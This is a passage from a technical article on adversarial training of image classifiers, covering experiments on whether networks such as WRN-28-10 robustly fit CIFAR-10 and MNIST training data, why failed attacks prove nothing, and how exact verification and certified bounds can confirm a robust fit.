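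This prevents overfitting by no longer requiring the network to label those examples correctly, which gives up a perfect robust fit. The proof assumes that the network cannot detect v rather than deriving this from the network's width or parameter count, so it does not predict how large a network must be to learn a given example robustly.

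## What adversarial training fits in practice, and how to check it

The convergence theorems require networks far wider than any in use, but networks of ordinary size come close to fitting their training data robustly. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million parameters reaches almost 100% *robust training accuracy*, the share of training images for which an attack finds no misclassified point within that radius.

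Most of these experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. It starts at a random input in the ball and takes a fixed number of steps, ten for PGD-10. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the input back into the ball if it has left. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step.

### Early experiments with network size

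Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST against PGD at a radius of 0.3, where ρ is 0.81. The smallest network had convolutional layers with two and four filters, followed by a fully connected layer with 64 units, for roughly 13,000 parameters. Trained this way, small networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. A network with 16 times as many filters and units, or about 3.3 million parameters, classified 89.3% of test images correctly under the strongest attack.

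The bound on the first layer does not explain the collapse, because even two filters can give that layer its full rank of 784 if they cover every pixel. The collapse also does not prove that small networks have no robust fit. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) used a modified training method that avoided the collapse at every size, except in one setting. However, avoiding collapse is much easier than fitting every image.

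Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 that correctly classified all of its training images under PGD attack, but only 47% of attacked test images.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked this gap during training. For a WRN-28-10 at radius 8/255, test error under PGD-10 fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the parameter count, lowered these figures to 41.8% and 48.8%, so the larger network still overfitted.

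The number of training images also matters, as the bounds would suggest. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), robust training accuracy gradually fell on most variants of MNIST as the training set grew from 1,000 images to its full size.

### Random labels

With true labels, similar images usually share a label, which makes them easier to fit than the worst-case datasets in the theory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, removed this help by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. They trained a WRN-28-10 against PGD-10 at radius 8/255 with two methods:

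- PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training, minimizes the loss on the attacked images.
- TRADES minimizes the loss on the original images, plus six times a measure of how much an attack can change the network's output probabilities.

With the true labels, both methods reached almost 100% robust training accuracy. With random labels, TRADES reached 99.55%, but PGD-AT did not converge.

The network was therefore large enough to withstand at least this attack on nearly every image, and PGD-AT failed because of the optimization. Dong and colleagues also tried PGD-AT on larger networks, including a WRN-70-16 with about seven times as many parameters, and it still failed. Other optimizers, other learning rates and a weaker training attack did not help. PGD-AT converged at a radius of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. A failed training run is thus weak evidence that a network is too small.

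They trace the failure to unstable gradients. When the weights change slightly, the worst input can jump to a different part of the ball, and the gradient of the adversarial loss jumps with it. They prove that this gradient changes by at most the change in the ordinary loss's gradient plus 2μK, where K measures how quickly the gradient varies with the input. The 2μK term stays the same however small the weight change is. The bound only shows that jumps are possible, but in their measurements the gradient of PGD-AT did change abruptly, while that of TRADES was smoother.

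TRADES avoids the problem by fitting the images first and the balls around them later. For about the first 25 passes through the data, its accuracy rose on the original images but not on the attacked ones. PGD-AT also converged on random labels when Dong and colleagues trained it first on the original images' loss and gradually shifted the weight to the attacked images' loss.

The same contrast between the methods appeared on other datasets and architectures, and in ℓ2 at a radius of 1. TRADES converged even on DenseNet-121, which has about 7 million parameters, although convergence could take longer.

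The WRN-28-10 has less than a quarter as many parameters as there are numbers in its training set, and far fewer than the 1.2 billion nonzero parameters of the explicit ℓ∞ construction. The two networks are not quite comparable, though, because the construction is correct on every ball, while the WRN-28-10's 99.55% accuracy under PGD-10 means the attack still finds errors in the balls around 225 of the 50,000 images. A stronger attack might find more.

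Some of those errors may be unavoidable. Random labels can reduce the separation, since two similar images of the same class now usually have different labels. If any such pair is closer than 16/255 in ℓ∞, the balls around the two images overlap and no network can label both balls correctly. The ratio of 0.30 for CIFAR-10 with its true labels therefore does not apply here. This might also be why TRADES fell short of 100% on SVHN, where even the true classes are closer together.

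Common training settings also reduce the fit. The table gives the robust training accuracy of TRADES on the same network and radius. Augmentation here means random crops and flips, weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Setting | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 99.65% | 99.55% |
| Weight decay | 99.53% | 99.53% |
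| Dropout | 99.40% | 92.23% |
| Augmentation | 97.03% | 86.10% |
| Weight decay and dropout | 99.20% | 81.57% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 97.28% | 69.62% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that these settings do not significantly affect the ability to memorize. The last row seems inconsistent with that conclusion, because about 15,000 images with random labels are still misclassified. Augmentation in particular makes the task larger because it increases N.

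### Larger radii

At a radius of 16/255, TRADES still converged when trained on random labels. At 32/255, neither method came near 100%, even with the true labels. Dong and colleagues again attribute this to unstable gradients.

But no method could have reached 100%, because this radius exceeds the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.106, or 27/255. A few overlapping pairs would account for only a few failed images, so overlap explains a large shortfall only if many pairs are closer than 64/255. Counting those pairs would show how much of the failure is due to the data and how much to the training.

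### Recent networks

In the most recent comparison by network size, Lee and Chung trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds and counted the images that all ten networks misclassified. The table gives their counts for PGD-AT. Each network misclassified at least these images, so the last column is a lower bound on its robust training error.

| Network | Parameters | Images that all ten got wrong | Robust training error |
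|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | about 2.3 million | 13,898 | at least 27.8% |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 8,360 | at least 16.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2,816 | at least 5.6% |
| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 2,608 | at least 5.2% |

Lee and Chung took each network at the point in training where its robust test accuracy peaked, so these are not the best fits the networks can achieve. Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for longer and without augmentation, and its error was close to zero. The table still shows that a network chosen for its performance on new images can be far from a robust fit, especially if it is small.

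The published figures for the leading CIFAR-10 models cover only test images, so they do not show whether any of these models robustly fits its training data. The main leaderboard, RobustBench, measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for radius 8/255, which average 53.4% on this measure. The most robust, a WRN-94-16, reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unperturbed images.

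Many leading models also train on far more than the original 50,000 images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) added 50 million synthetic images from a generative model, and its larger transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. In a shorter test of a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, robust test accuracy was 56.9% with the CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic. Fitting a thousand times as many images perfectly and robustly would be a much larger task, and these models are not meant to do it.

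Wu and colleagues give a second example in which the result depended on the optimizer. With stochastic gradient descent, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% accuracy on unperturbed test images, and they list no AutoAttack result for it. With the Lion optimizer, it reached 94.35%, and 71.31% under AutoAttack. They took the learning rate for gradient descent from work on convolutional networks, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap. For a WRN-28-10, the two optimizers gave nearly the same results.

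Other studies of how robustness changes with network size use weaker criteria than a robust fit. Von Berg and colleagues found that the distance to the decision boundary grows with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only on average. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points, but those attacks include random noise and masks, which do not search for the worst input in a ball around the original.

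### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A network does not robustly fit the training data if it misclassifies even one point inside a ball. Failing to find such a point does not prove a robust fit, because stronger attacks often find errors that weaker ones miss. All figures in this table are accuracies on test images.

| Network | Radius | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 93.2% (PGD, 40 steps) | 89.3% (PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts) |
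| Dong and colleagues, ResNet-18 with PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.9% (PGD-10) | 41.8% (AutoAttack) |
| Dong and colleagues, ResNet-18 with TRADES, SVHN | 8/255 | 59.5% (PGD-10) | 40.4% (AutoAttack) |

The gap can be much larger when the training attack is weak. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained with FGSM at radius 8/255 correctly classified 84.89% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images and none under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals this kind of failure. The overfitting their own paper studies does not show up on the training images, because the network does resist the attack there.

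A weak attack can also make larger networks look more robust than smaller ones when they aren't. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted gradient-following attacks better than narrow ones did, apparently because the wider networks had smaller gradients. But they were no more robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimization problem to find a small perturbation that changes the predicted label.

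To test a claimed fit, one should therefore run several different attacks on every training image, with many random starts. One can also check the attacks themselves by running them with a very large radius. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the radius is at least 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally sized classes is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is missing some errors.

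### Exact verification and certified bounds

Only a proof can confirm that a whole ball has the right label. Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU network is linear once it is known which units are on. Take a unit with input t and output a, where t lies between l and u for every input in the ball. If l is at least 0, then a = t, and if u is at most 0, then a = 0. Otherwise, the verifier adds a variable z that is 0 or 1 and requires

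a ≥ 0, a ≥ t, a ≤ uz, a ≤ t − l(1 − z).

These conditions force a = t when z = 1 and a = 0 when z = 0. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs then searches for the maximum, over all inputs in the ball and all wrong labels, of the wrong label's score minus the right label's score. If this maximum is negative, the network gives every input in the ball the right label.

An exact proof may have to cover up to 2ᵏ cases when k units are undecided. A WRN-28-10 applies about 2.3 million ReLUs to each CIFAR-10 image. If the radius is small, many of them are settled in advance, but the rest can still make an exact proof impractical, and confirming a robust fit takes a proof for each of 50,000 images. Rice and colleagues note that such methods do not always scale to large convolutional networks.

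Methods that need less computation replace the exact range of outputs with a wider one. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit separately, layer by layer. If the final limits rule out every wrong label, the network certainly classifies every point in the ball correctly. If they do not, the network may still be robust.

The two-unit network f(x) = 1 + σ(x + 0.5) − σ(x − 0.5) shows how loose the limits can be. It outputs exactly 2 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, the ball of radius 0.5 around the training point 1. On that ball the first unit ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. The interval method bounds the output only between 1 and 3, because it does not account for the fact that the two units rise together and their increases cancel. If the output is rounded to the nearest label, the method can certify only radii below 0.25, although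 the label is correct at every radius below 1.

Including the certified limits in the training loss can reduce this looseness. Randomized smoothing instead takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Its certificate holds with high probability and applies to the vote, not to the original network.

Combining attacks with certificates leaves fewer images for exact verification. A successful attack proves that an image fails, and a certificate that is quick to compute can prove that an image passes, so only the remaining images need exact verification. If verifying those would take too much computation, we still know that the robust training accuracy is at least the share of images that the certificates cover and at most the share that survives the attacks.

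### Why a network falls short

When a network fails to reach a robust fit, the cause may be its size, its training or the data. The tests below are roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping balls | Find the closest training points with different labels | They are at most 2μ apart |
| Weight precision | Run the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic, then retrain in it | The errors disappear |
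| Early stopping or regularization | Train to the end without augmentation, weight decay or dropout | Robust training error falls close to zero |
| First layer too narrow | Check whether it merges balls with different labels, then widen only that layer | It merges some, and the wider layer fixes the errors |
| Optimization | Train the same network with another method or optimizer | At least one run succeeds |
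| Too few parameters | Enlarge the later layers and repeat with several methods | Only the larger networks succeed |

Early stopping is an especially common cause of incomplete fit. At every width Rice and colleagues tried, the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final checkpoint. A downloaded model that was chosen for its test performance therefore probably doesn't fit its training data completely.

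For ℓ2 balls, the first-layer check works like the one for principal components. It projects all the training images onto the row space of the first weight matrix and finds the closest two with different labels. If they are less than 2μ apart after the projection, their projected balls overlap, so the layer gives the same output for some point in each ball. Different weights in a layer of the same width might avoid this, which is why the test also includes retraining with a wider layer. In a standard wide residual network, the first layer has 16 filters at every pixel of a three-channel image, so it can have full rank and is unlikely to cause the overlap.

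It is much harder to show that a network has too few parameters, because a better training method might succeed where the others failed. One way to test the training method is to give it a problem known to have a solution. One can build such a problem from a trained network of the same architecture by keeping only the images for which a certificate proves that the network's label is constant on the whole ball, and using those labels, right or wrong, as the new training labels. The architecture can fit this data robustly because the trained network already does. If training from new random weights fails, the optimization caused the failure. If it succeeds here but fails on the original labels, a lack of parameters becomes more likely, though the new labels may also be easier to learn.
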